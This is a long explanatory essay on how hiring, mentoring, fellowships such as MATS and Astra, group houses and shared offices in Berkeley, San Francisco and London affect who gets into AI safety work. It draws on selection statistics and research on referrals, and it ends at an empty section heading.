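# How social life in the Bay Area and London shapes who gets into AI safety work

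## What are the AI safety hubs, and what would it mean for their social life to act as a gatekeeper?

AI safety is research, policy and support work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Some people in the field test whether AI models deceive their users or would help somebody make a weapon. Others draft regulation or advise governments, and many support this work by making grants, running training programmes and managing offices. The field is small and young, and much of it is based in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. People in the field call a city or region with many AI safety organisations and their staff a hub.

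Colleagues in the hubs often share more than work, and may live in the same house, rent desks in the same building, go to the same parties and read the same websites. Newcomers often ask whether that social life also determines who gets hired, but few people have tried to measure whether it does.

### The employers, and why they gathered where they did

OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London build some of the most capable AI systems, and each has safety teams of its own. Around them stand nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, both in Berkeley, which test models or work out how to keep an untrustworthy one under control. University groups include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Governments came later. Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, and researchers, companies and other governments rely on its evaluations of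 more than 30 leading models, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Then there are the funders, of which the largest is Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and it has put more than $530 million into reducing risks from AI since 2016, by the reckoning of Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*. (Coefficient Giving also funds Justen's employer, as Justen discloses.)

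The early organisations came to the Bay Area before the AI companies did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, moved there in February 2005, and the charity evaluator GiveWell, which Open Philanthropy grew out of, completed its move from New York in February 2013 (Ruby, *The SF Bay Area*). By one account, both moved to be closer to their donors. OpenAI followed in 2015, and in 2021 seven of its senior staff left to found Anthropic. The companies may now draw more people to the area than the early organisations do. An organiser's undated notes, *Thoughts on running an office & community space in San Francisco*, list AI companies and technology start-ups first among the reasons for choosing the city, and describe its effective altruism scene as weak compared with London's or New York's. The notes add that people dislike crossing the bridge, so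 the Bay Area has at least two social scenes, one in San Francisco and one in Berkeley.

London had Google DeepMind, and Oxford, where effective altruism began, is an hour away. The government then began testing AI there, and American AI companies are now arriving too. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for record amounts of London office space by the summer of 2026.

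Personal connections played a part in this history from the start. Justen recounts that in 2010, at a party after a conference on the future of AI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to the investor Peter Thiel. Within weeks, Thiel made the first major investment in the company.

### Two communities behind the field

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the best ways to do good. It supplied many of AI safety's first funders and staff. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The movement first focused on global poverty. Some of its thinkers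 then argued that people not yet born matter too, and that human extinction would be the worst loss because it would remove every future life. This argument led to concern about AI, and by 2019 leading members ranked uncontrolled AI as the most pressing extinction threat. In a 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite, members were 68.8% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32.4.

Many people who work in AI safety now keep their distance from EA, for several reasons. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, once the public face of the movement, was convicted of fraud. In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration made "effective altruism" a term of abuse for anyone who wanted AI regulated. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an early figure in the movement, now distances himself from it, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective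 altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Other critics, including Williams (2026) in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argue that the movement has grown too close to the companies it worries about. Members also disagree over ideas, and *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026), written from inside the movement, points out that many of them, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI is going to kill everyone. The label is therefore a poor guide to who belongs to which circle, because somebody can decline it and still have dinner every week with people who accept it.

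The rationalist community is the network around the website LessWrong, centred on Berkeley and concerned with clear reasoning and risks from AI. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026), a blogger who has watched the community from close by for nearly twenty years, dates its beginning to the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006 or 2007 and describes its growth into a wide range of institutions. Yudkowsky is its best-known writer. Through the 2010s LessWrong was one of the few places where people discussed human-level AI as a serious prospect, and several people who later became prominent in the industry read it. The rationalist and EA networks overlap heavily but quarrel. In Justen's account, people near Yudkowsky tend to see Anthropic as one more company building a dangerous technology, while people near Coefficient Giving tend to see it as the careful competitor that might set a better standard. A newcomer who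 expresses a firm opinion of Anthropic may therefore please one employer and worry another.

### How many people, and where

There is no reliable count of people working in AI safety. The most detailed public estimate, from September 2025, was about 1,100 full-time equivalents, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Its compiler used a search engine and an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites, and estimated how many staff at each worked on safety. The total therefore leaves out people who do safety work at organisations that do not present themselves as part of the field.

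The list undercounts some organisations and overcounts others. It gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 technical staff, but a member of the center put the number at about 18. It credited a Cambridge centre with 25 people, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, an older estimate based on 2022 staff lists, gave averages of 196 people in technical work and 151 in governance, but the top of each range was seven times the bottom. For the AI companies alone, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

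A better count may be coming. In the spring of 2026, MATS, which runs one of the field's best-known research fellowships, paid for a map of every AI safety organisation, and the contractor expected a formal report later in the year. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* list one man at four organisations and mention others like him, and explain that frequent funders often take leadership or advisory posts at the places they fund. This overlap makes it harder to count the people in the field, and it is also a small piece of evidence that the field is tightly knit.

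The evidence is weaker for cities. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* names San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the places where most of the talent is, which matches what people in the field generally believe, but it gives no numbers. The closest available figures are for effective altruists, many of whom work on other problems. A survey of the movement put 6.5 to 8.8% of them in the Bay Area and 5.3 to 7.3% in London. Among the highly engaged, 32% lived in the Bay Area, London, Oxford or Cambridge. The share living outside these places has been rising.

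The geography of published research is very different. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a count of AI safety papers by institution, puts American institutions in nine of the top ten places and Tsinghua University in Beijing in fifth. Oxford enters the top ten only among highly cited papers, where Carnegie Mellon, in Pittsburgh, leads. A separate tracker found a dedicated AI safety organisation or funder behind 5 of the 9 safety papers it identified for 2019 and 150 of the 954 for 2026. An AI model sorted those papers by title and abstract, and the line between safety and neighbouring subjects is blurry, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the share has clearly fallen. Friendships in Berkeley or London can hardly decide who studies AI safety in Pittsburgh or Beijing. If they decide anything, it is who gets into the dedicated organisations, company safety teams and funders, which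 provide most of the field's specialised jobs and grants.

### The route on paper

A newcomer who asks how to get into those organisations will usually hear about a series of steps. The first is an introductory course, often free and online. The second is a fellowship, a fixed-term training or research programme that usually provides a mentor and a stipend. A short contract or trial period may follow, and then a job.

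*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes that accept people without a referral or a place in a university laboratory. Most say they require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. But they recruit only once or twice a year and close quickly, and many of the coming winter's programmes had already closed applications by October 2026. This route into the field can work. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports that people from its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the AI Security Institute in 2025.

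The career ladder narrows towards the top. Fellowships may train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice as many as the 2025 count found working in the entire field. Employers also often want experience. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* analysed 69 vacancies taken from organisations' own hiring systems. Only 11 stated a minimum number of years, but the median among those was four. The ladder suits researchers best. Few programmes train people to run operations or organise the field, although employers say such people are hard to find.

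### What informal gatekeeping would be

Informal gatekeeping happens when people influence who enters a field through acquaintance, invitation and custom, rather than through a stated rule that anyone can see, such as a minimum of four years' experience. People can do this without intending to. A team leader who needs a researcher by March and asks three friends for names excludes everyone those friends have never met, but may believe they were only saving time.

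Knowing somebody can help a candidate in several ways, and it is worth keeping them apart because they call for different remedies.

The simplest advantage is *news*, such as hearing from a friend that a team is about to hire or that a fellowship will open for ten days next month. An employer can remove most of this advantage by advertising the post widely and early enough.

*Context* is the field's word for a candidate's familiarity with its ideas, organisations, people and history. It helps candidates describe themselves in terms an employer understands. Suppose an engineer from the nuclear industry has spent ten years proving to inspectors that a reactor will fail safely. AI companies need that skill, but the engineer may describe it in terms that mean nothing to the person reading the application. A friend in the field could fix the covering letter in an evening. Courses and reading lists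 can give some of the same help to people who have no such friend.

An *endorsement* is someone's word that a candidate is good, and it is by far the hardest to replace. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 and concluded that the strongest signal in hiring was having worked with the candidate, or hearing praise from a trusted colleague who had. Ordinary academic references counted for little, since professors praise all their students. A job board cannot supply an endorsement, so a stranger has to find a way to work in front of someone whose judgement the employer already trusts. This is one reason fellowships matter so much.

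### What would prove it

Even if nearly everyone at an AI safety organisation has friends at five others, that doesn't show that friendship got them in. Suppose 45 of the 50 people in an office have close friends elsewhere in the field. All 45 might have found their jobs through those friends, or none might have, because people also make friends after they are hired, especially in a hub. Somebody who cares enough about AI risk to move to Berkeley will probably meet more people there and also study harder and apply for more jobs, so friendships and success can rise together without one causing the other. A survey of staff also leaves out the people whom employers turned down.

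Employers and fellowships could gather better evidence by recording whom applicants knew before deciding on their applications. An employer could then compare candidates with equal marks on an anonymous work test to see whether those with connections received more offers. Fellowships could follow applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a place in a hub, since the two groups should be nearly alike at the start. Employers could also report how many posts they fill without advertising, and test whether different people get through when the first reader cannot see names or referees. No AI safety employer appears to have published a comparison of this kind.

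To tell whether social life acts as a gatekeeper, we have to compare equally able people, because endorsements can be accurate. A manager who has watched somebody work for three months knows things that no interview would reveal, and may choose well by relying on them. That could explain why connected candidates do better on average. Gatekeeping here means the disadvantage faced by a candidate who is just as good but whom nobody has watched work. Employers' own statements, like those in the MATS interviews, are good evidence that they use endorsements, but can't show how many able strangers lose out as a result, because the employers never met them.

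## How much hiring and mentoring depends on knowing people?

Nobody has counted how many AI safety jobs organisations fill without advertising them, but two people close to the job market have guessed. The field-builder gergo (2025), who works to bring new people into AI safety, suggested in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* that organisations might fill 30 to 50% of paid roles without an advertised hiring round open to anyone. Conor Barnes, commenting under the post, had the same impression but thought the share depended heavily on seniority, and put it above 80% for senior hires and at something like 20% for junior ones.

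Both figures are informed guesses. The post draws on conversations with dozens of experienced professionals at conferences, which can reveal jobs that outsiders missed but are a poor way to count them. Both writers also refer to "the movement", which seems to include effective altruist organisations outside AI safety. The figure from gergo also includes people who raise money for their own projects, and those jobs could not have been advertised because they did not exist until the people who hold them found the money.

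The two guesses are compatible if between one sixth and half of all hires are senior. On Barnes's figures, if a share *s* of hires are senior, the unadvertised share of all hires is 0.8*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*), or 0.2 + 0.6*s*. This is 30% when one sixth of hires are senior and 50% when half are.

*The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026), the count of 69 vacancies, found that 46% had a senior title and only 6% were open to people early in their careers. The 46% falls within the range given earlier for the senior share of hires, but the count covers only advertised posts, and if Barnes is right, most senior posts are never advertised. Correcting for that gives a senior share of about 77% and implies that about two thirds of all jobs go unadvertised, which is more than gergo guessed. I would not put much weight on the correction, since the count covers eight organisations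 on one day, and senior posts that are hard to fill stay open longer and so turn up more often. The available numbers are too limited to give a precise senior share, but they suggest that unadvertised hiring is common, and probably much more common at senior level.

### What an outsider loses

From the same guess, gergo concluded that people who only answer advertisements cut their chances by about half. That does not follow.

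Suppose 100 jobs come up in a year and 1,000 equally able people want them, of whom 100 know the employers. If employers advertise every job and choose fairly, everyone has a 10% chance. If they instead quietly give 50 of the jobs to people they know, the other 950 people compete for the remaining 50, and an outsider's chance falls by about half, to 5.3%. But suppose the candidates aren't equally able, and the 50 people hired quietly were the strongest. They would have won 50 of the jobs in an open competition too, so the outsiders' chance would have been 5.3% either way. The loss to outsiders depends on how many of the quietly filled jobs they could have won in an open competition, which nobody knows.

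The average is also misleading for most of the people it covers. If Barnes is right, a new graduate can see about four fifths of the junior jobs, while someone with fifteen years' experience can see at most a fifth of the senior ones. Experienced people may have more to gain from an introduction than students, although students are usually the first to be told to network.

### How people get jobs that nobody advertised

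In a closed hiring round, a manager who needs a policy researcher, for example, asks colleagues, funders and friends for names, then interviews or tests only those people, perhaps half a dozen. Candidates may first hear about the job through a message asking whether they would be interested.

A referral is one person's recommendation of another. It often supplies the names for a closed round, but it can also help in an open one. For example, when a staff member tells the manager that an applicant is worth a look, the manager carefully reads an application they might otherwise have skimmed.

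Volunteer work can become a job when the people running a project see that a volunteer's work is good and find money to pay for more of it. A contract arranged at a conference can lead to a job in a similar way, except that the newcomer is paid from the start. They meet someone with a small task to hand out and do it well, and the organisation offers them a post instead of running a hiring round. In both cases, knowing someone only gets the newcomer a chance to work, and the job offer depends on how well they do it. This is fairer to strangers than a closed hiring round, but it favours people who can afford to wait. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* describes six months in which its writer treated paid work like a side project while seeking advice, attending a conference and offering services to organisations. By the end, the writer had promising leads but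 no confirmed contract.

Employers have practical reasons for hiring like this. Open rounds in the field are long, with several interviews, timed work tests and sometimes a trial of a day or a week. In one case gergo heard about, an organisation flew its two finalists to the office to work beside the team for a week. Each extra applicant adds work, and there are many more applicants than there used to be. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that the MATS fellowship received 878 completed applications for one round and 2,210 three rounds later.

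Managers also fear a bad hire. gergo writes that funders, who care about how organisations treat their staff, can see a dismissal as a warning sign. The managers whom MATS Research interviewed also worried that a recruit who needed more help than expected would take it from somebody else, because a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. That is one reason they give so much weight to a trusted colleague's recommendation. According to the same interviews, the big AI companies rely heavily on existing engineers to build safety measures into products, because those engineers already know the company's systems. An outsider cannot gain that knowledge by socialising more.

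Some employers recruit openly. Coefficient Giving advertises for grantmakers and senior generalists, and one of its staff writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that it routinely closes rounds with fewer hires than planned. This may be because suitable strangers are rare, or because the selection favours people who already know the field. David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group, commented under gergo's post that groups in the field had recruited a bit too much from their own circle. Kristoffersson set out to recruit more widely and did not mind whether candidates knew the field's people or vocabulary, as long as they took AI risk seriously and had thought about it.

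Quiet hiring also happens outside AI safety. Another commenter, Peter Drotos, came from the hardware industry, where headhunters approach experienced people every week about jobs they haven't asked about. But headhunters are paid to find strangers, while a manager who asks friends for names will mostly hear about friends of friends.

### How newcomers find a mentor

A mentor in AI safety is usually an experienced researcher who guides a newcomer's project, meets them about once a week and can later vouch for them. Newcomers can find a mentor by writing to a researcher whose work they admire, by meeting one socially or through an organised fellowship. Three of the best-known fellowships are MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program and Astra.

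MATS is the best documented of them, because MATS (2026) analysed its own selection in unusual detail. Its summer 2026 programme was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS's *Summer 2026* lists Anthropic's Alignment Science team, Britain's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research among the hosts. Before that round, mentors mostly reviewed their own applicants. In 2026 MATS put a central review in front of them. An AI model first screened out people who clearly fell short, and then scored the rest on research, technical and social skills. Those who did well applied to particular mentors, who could set tests, hold interviews and draw up a ranked list. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports how many were left at each point:

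| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 2,203 | 100% |
| Past the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Work test, interview or similar | 519 | 23.6% |
| Place on a mentor's list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The steps have stayed broadly the same for the programme that starts in January 2027. MATS asks for the contact details of two referees with the first form, but contacts them only later. The fellowship lasts twelve weeks and takes place in Berkeley and London, with remote places for some fellows, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*.

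Anthropic's programme runs for four months, with Anthropic employees as mentors. Fellows receive $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing and other research costs, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. They work remotely or in shared spaces in Berkeley or London. Applicants for the January 2027 start need strong Python skills but no experience in machine learning, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

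Constellation, which runs a shared AI safety office in Berkeley, also runs the Astra fellowship. Astra pays fellows $8,400 a month, and the current programme runs from September 2026 to February 2027 in Berkeley or, for fellows based in Britain, at the London Initiative for Safe AI. For technical applicants, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists an initial screening, a coding test with a reference check, work tests and an interview. Strategy and governance applicants face a similar process without the standard coding test, but Constellation expects the strongest of them to have "deep familiarity with catastrophic risks from AI" before they arrive, according to its *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*.

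Many fellows go on to work in the field. In its 2026 call for applications, MATS says that 80% of its fellows who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security and that 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. Constellation says the figure for Astra's first cohort is over 80%. Anthropic offered full-time jobs to between 25% and 50% of the fellows in its earlier cohorts, but this figure covers only one employer, so it is not comparable with the other two.

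None of this shows how many participants would have found such work anyway. Programmes as selective as MATS, which accepts one applicant in eighteen, end up with able, determined people who already had good prospects. The 63 people on MATS's 2026 waiting list, whom mentors also ranked, would make a good comparison group.

When MATS surveyed 123 former fellows in 2025, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Connections and references together were mentioned more often than skills. The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more likely to answer.

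### Do open applications replace introductions?

Nearly three quarters of the applicants on mentors' lists in summer 2026 (140 of 189) had no referee at an AI safety organisation, but applicants who had one were much more likely to be ranked. Mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants with such a referee and 7.2% of everybody else, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. No other kind of referee was associated with as large a difference. Mentors ranked 4.4% of applicants with a referee from an unrelated industry, compared with 9.2% of those without one.

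This is close to the evidence one would want from an employer, but it does not prove favouritism. Applicants with a referee in the field have usually worked with that person, so they have relevant experience as well as a useful contact. People who dropped out or failed early often listed no referees, which widens the gap. Even so, the advantage persisted among those who reached the mentors, who could read the references. Among the 791 people who got that far in the empirical track, which is for experimental research, the share with a referee in the field was about 14 percentage points higher for those the mentors ranked than for those they passed over. This difference is calculated from the statistics in the analysis.

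MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* examined whether mentors were right to care about referees, using 86 fellows from the previous round. Mentors gave an average of 7.65 out of 10 to fellows who had applied with a referee in the field and 7.31 to the others. For the 59 fellows whose scores from MATS's own reviewers could also be compared, knowing about the referee added nothing to how well those scores predicted the mentors' ratings. The reviewers had apparently picked up the same information from the rest of the application. The sample is small and includes only people whom MATS admitted.

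The analysis also helps explain why employers want more than an application form. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports that, in three earlier rounds, the information MATS had when people applied accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. It also reports that a standard coding test predicted who got in but not who then did well. Part of this weakness is statistical, because people who have all passed the same test differ less in their scores. But if forms and tests predict so little, it is reasonable for an employer to trust a former mentor's opinion.

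That makes the fellowship place itself what people compete for, so part of the selection now happens at that stage. Constellation encourages Astra applicants to name a referee who is "part of the Constellation network when possible". This is optional, but it favours people who already know somebody inside. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* places MATS, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows in the last and most competitive stage of preparation, after introductory courses and easier programmes, though the writer chose the placements with the help of an AI model and admits that they are debatable. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* shows that about a quarter of its applicants in summer 2026 had applied before, and that mentors ranked 15.2% of them, against 6.2% of first-timers. Some will have improved in the meantime, and others will simply have learned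 how to write the application.

Applicants who shared the programme's view of which risks matter also did better. MATS asked applicants to put the risks from AI in order of importance and compared their answers with its own order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants who came closest to that order and 3.8% of the fifth who were furthest from it. It hardly mattered how many types of earlier involvement in AI safety an applicant listed. Newcomers can learn the expected answer from reading alone, though it helps to have a friend who tells them that MATS expects a particular answer.

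An earlier relationship can count for more than a central score. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, runs a selection process parallel to the main one, and 23 of his trainees were among the applicants that summer. Fourteen of them missed the score needed to reach mentors, but eight of those 14 still ended up on a mentor's list, according to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*. None of the 892 other empirical research applicants who missed that score and had no special route ended up on a list, partly because they had almost no way of reaching a mentor. The trainees may well have deserved their places, but the 892 may have included equally good people whom nobody had seen at work.

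### What research on other labour markets adds

Sociologists and economists have studied these questions in much larger labour markets. In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a study of professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of the 54 who had heard of their job through a contact, about 17% saw that person often, 56% occasionally and 28% rarely. His explanation was that close friends move in the same circles and hear the same news, whereas an acquaintance, or weak tie, brings news from elsewhere. Wang and Uzzi (2022) point out that the theory became standard in social science without anyone testing it causally.

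LinkedIn made such a test possible while adjusting the program that suggests "People You May Know". It randomly varied how many strong and weak ties the program recommended to different users, according to Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job*. A team led by Karthik Rajkumar of LinkedIn then compared what happened to those users. Over five years, the experiments covered more than 20 million people, who formed about 2 billion new connections and took 600,000 new jobs. The team counted a connection as leading to a job if one person joined the other's employer at least a year after they had connected and at least a year after the other had started there.

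In the experiment, weak ties were more useful than strong ones, although simple correlations had suggested the opposite. The chance that a new connection led to a job rose with the number of mutual contacts up to about ten, and then fell. Contacts who exchanged the fewest messages helped most. The advantage of weak ties was larger in industries that depend heavily on software, but there the team could measure only job applications, not jobs. Each new connection had well under a 1% chance of leading to a job.

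This is mildly good news for newcomers to AI safety, because an acquaintance at each of several organisations may be more useful than a close friend at one, and takes less time to make. But the study's data could not show what the contacts did, and the pattern fits contacts passing on news better than it fits them endorsing candidates. A LinkedIn contact who never exchanges messages with a candidate can mention a vacancy but can hardly say whether the candidate is any good at research. Managers in AI safety value the word of someone who has worked with the candidate, so the most useful contact may be a former mentor, who can be a weak tie socially and still know the candidate's work very well.

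*The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks and colleagues, 2015) used personnel records to compare referred and non-referred workers at nine large firms in call centres, road haulage and high technology. Referred applicants had similar measured skills to the others but were more likely to get an offer and to accept it. Once hired, they were about as productive on most measures, though referred drivers had fewer accidents and referred high-tech workers produced more patents. The clearest difference was that referred workers were much less likely to quit.

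In those firms, a connection helped people get hired even when they looked no more skilled on paper. This is close to gatekeeping as defined here, though an employer could reply that referrals provided information missing from the records, and the patents somewhat support that reply. AI safety research resembles the high-tech firms more than the call centres, but a large company gets referrals from thousands of employees with many different friends, while a small field may rely repeatedly on the same few hundred people.

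An organisation of ten people benefits a good deal when staff stay, but hiring through referrals may not be the only way to keep them. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment in a grocery chain, which introduced referral programmes in randomly chosen stores. Staff departures fell by 15% in those stores, even though the programmes produced only a modest number of extra referrals. Most of the improvement came from workers nobody had referred, who also stayed longer. The researchers' best explanation was that employees like having a say in hiring. Research staff may respond differently from supermarket staff, but an AI safety organisation might get some of the same benefit by advertising its posts and letting the whole team help choose.

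## What happens in group houses, parties and shared offices that affects a career?

In the hubs, candidates often meet the people who might refer them over dinner at someone's house or lunch at someone's office. The fullest description of how a stranger gets invited to these meals is a guide for visitors to Berkeley, which two members of the local effective altruism community wrote in the summer of 2022. Its details are now out of date, and they describe an unusually busy season, when several training programmes had brought people in from elsewhere.

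### Rooms, dinners and parties

A group house is a shared home whose residents usually belong to the same community. Those in Berkeley housed three to nine people and often had a room free for short or long stays. High rents were one reason to share. A private room within a fifteen-minute walk of downtown cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month, while people sharing a bedroom paid $900 to $1,200 each.

Residents posted openings, and occasionally a free couch, in Facebook groups where visitors could also post what they were looking for. People could join one active housing directory only if an existing user invited them. By August, a house called the Lodge had no space for guests for several weeks, and the guide asked readers to stop contacting the house about rooms.

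The Lodge and a second house, the Burrow, held monthly dinners that appeared on the public list of community events. There were also picnics, hikes and a group chat for finding climbing partners. Hosts announced some of their parties on a Facebook page and mentioned others only to people they knew. Newcomers were warned that it could be hard to get started without already knowing somebody, and were pointed to volunteers they could write to. A stranger could therefore find the monthly dinners on the public list, but might need to meet someone there to hear about the unannounced parties.

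People don't hold these dinners in order to hire, but a guest could spend an evening beside a grantmaker without realising it.

The arrangement best suits people who can move easily. A 23-year-old can share a bedroom in Berkeley for a month and meet whoever visits, but a lawyer with a spouse, two children and a mortgage in Leeds can't, however useful that lawyer would be to the field. If Barnes is right that most senior jobs go unadvertised, the people who most need introductions are often the least able to live where they could get them.

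### Offices and their guests

A member office is a shared workplace open only to selected organisations or individuals. Berkeley had two main ones in 2022. The team behind LessWrong ran Lightcone, which about 140 people could use and about 40 used in a given week. Redwood Research ran Constellation, which had no application form and mostly housed the staff of established organisations, including Open Philanthropy. People could apply to Lightcone, but places were few and, according to the guide, the criteria were "not always legible", so a rejected applicant might never learn why.

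Members of either office could bring guests, so most outsiders got in through a friend who was a member. The meals were recommended as a good way to meet people. Lightcone's staff estimated that 500 to 600 people used the office while it was open, counting guests and partygoers, which is about four times the number who had access in the summer of 2022.

Space was scarce partly because it was expensive. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month, or about $2,750 for each of the 40 weekly users. Oliver Habryka, who founded the office, closed it in March 2023 and published the reasoning, which appears in the forum thread *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* (Habryka, 2023). Most of it concerned doubts, deepened by the collapse of FTX, about whether the movement around the office was doing good at all. But Habryka also described giving in to strong social pressure to keep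 out "interesting but socially slightly awkward people", and later seeing this as probably a terrible mistake. Habryka thought the arrival of the two offices had made inner circles worse, and even the founder of one of the offices worried about being left out.

This is stronger evidence than most complaints about cliques because it is an unflattering admission by the person who decided who got in. It shows that at least one office turned people away for something other than the quality of their work, but not how many people. An office manager also has some reason to care whether members get along. Still, anyone Lightcone excluded on those grounds also missed the lunches, and an employer who recruited over lunch would never have known about the exclusion.

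It is less certain how useful the lunches were. A colleague of Habryka's, explaining the decision to close the office, thought that few new projects had come out of collaborations there, except between people who already had a long history. Constellation, in a call for visiting researchers, describes people who start talking in the building and are soon "working on something together". Neither gave a count, and each was making a case, Constellation to attract applicants and the colleague to justify the closure.

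### Getting a desk in 2026

Constellation is now an independent centre with seven floors and more than 25 organisations. Its neighbour FAR.Labs belongs to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that had worked from the Lightcone office and opened its own the month Lightcone's closed. Later that year FAR.Labs had about 30 members, mostly from four organisations, according to *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* (2023). Lightcone's team had bought a run-down Berkeley hotel and turned it into Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet that groups rent for conferences, retreats and training programmes.

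The terms below come from Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, Constellation's page for founders, FAR.AI's *Programs* and the venue-hire site Tagvenue.

| Place | Who can use it | How they get in | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation, Visiting Fellowship | People already working full-time on AI safety, for three to six months | Application, with a new group each quarter; anyone may refer a candidate by email | Free, with housing, travel and weekday meals, but no stipend |
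| Constellation, Founders Residency | Three to six teams starting an organisation, for six months | Application, references, then one or two conversations | Free |
| FAR.Labs | Individuals and organisations working on trustworthy and secure AI | Application | Free for up to four weeks, then a fee meant to cover costs |
| Lighthaven | Groups that rent space, and their guests | Booking, or a place at somebody's event | From $150 per person for 24 hours |

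A stranger can now find out much more about how to join Constellation than in 2022, when it had no application form. The conditions still favour people who have already made progress in the field. Visiting fellows must already work in the field full-time and need a salary or savings, though Constellation offers to help applicants for whom money is a barrier. Founders need references and a plan they have tested with people who know the area. Both groups must be in the building at least three days a week on average. The realistic ways into Constellation for someone who hasn't yet worked in AI safety are a fellowship such as Astra or a friend's guest pass.

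Some access is still discretionary. Constellation also offers short visits and continuing access to "select individuals and teams", but its list of programmes gives no price or criteria. FAR.AI does state a rule for its research grants, which are separate from its desks. It considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it has few people to evaluate proposals. A good proposal cannot make up for the lack of a nomination, at least until FAR.AI holds the open calls it plans.

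Constellation's programme for founders shows plainly how sharing a building can lead to a hire. It promises introductions to funders, including some who make grants of $250,000 and up. In its sample day, the founder goes for a walk at half past one with an adviser from Constellation's staff, who introduces someone who "might be your first engineer". If the founder hired that engineer, it would be a hiring round closed to outside applicants, with one candidate. Constellation does advertise its own vacancies widely, and in 2025 the popular blog Astral Codex Ten listed several of them in *Open Thread 406*.

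Lighthaven is the easiest of the Berkeley places to enter for an evening. Outside organisations ran almost all of its events in 2025, so there is no single membership list. In December that year, visitors could buy a day pass for $30 or a month's access for $500, according to a copy of its booking page on Longterm Wiki. Knowing people still helps. *Every Bay Area “Walled Compound”*, a comic sketch of life there by davekasten, mentions cheap last-minute rooms "for those in the know". Lightcone Infrastructure left out the street address when it announced the venue in 2023 in *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings*, mainly to protect the privacy of people renting it.

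Getting into an event does not by itself do much for anyone. In *Public hands*, a hostile report for the Oakland Review of Books, Thornton (2026) describes going to a Lighthaven event about AI risk at a friend's suggestion. When the moderator asked sceptics to raise their hands, Thornton and the friend did so and were sent to another room with one of the panellists. A guest who shared the hosts' worries might have spent that time meeting researchers.

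In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure guessed that about ten of the thousand most important conversations in the Bay Area that year had taken place during its own events at Lighthaven, the venue it owns. The guess can't be checked, because nobody has a list of those conversations.

San Francisco has a more open alternative in Mox, a shared office that opened in early 2025. A year later it had 183 members and 50 to 80 people on a typical day, and had held 377 events. Staff of 19 partner organisations can drop in free, and others can come on its public days. At one AI safety coworking day, anyone who registered online could talk to Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund without an introduction. Mox still chooses the organisations that rent its private offices by how well they fit, so its openness applies mainly to events and shared desks.

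### A summer inside Constellation

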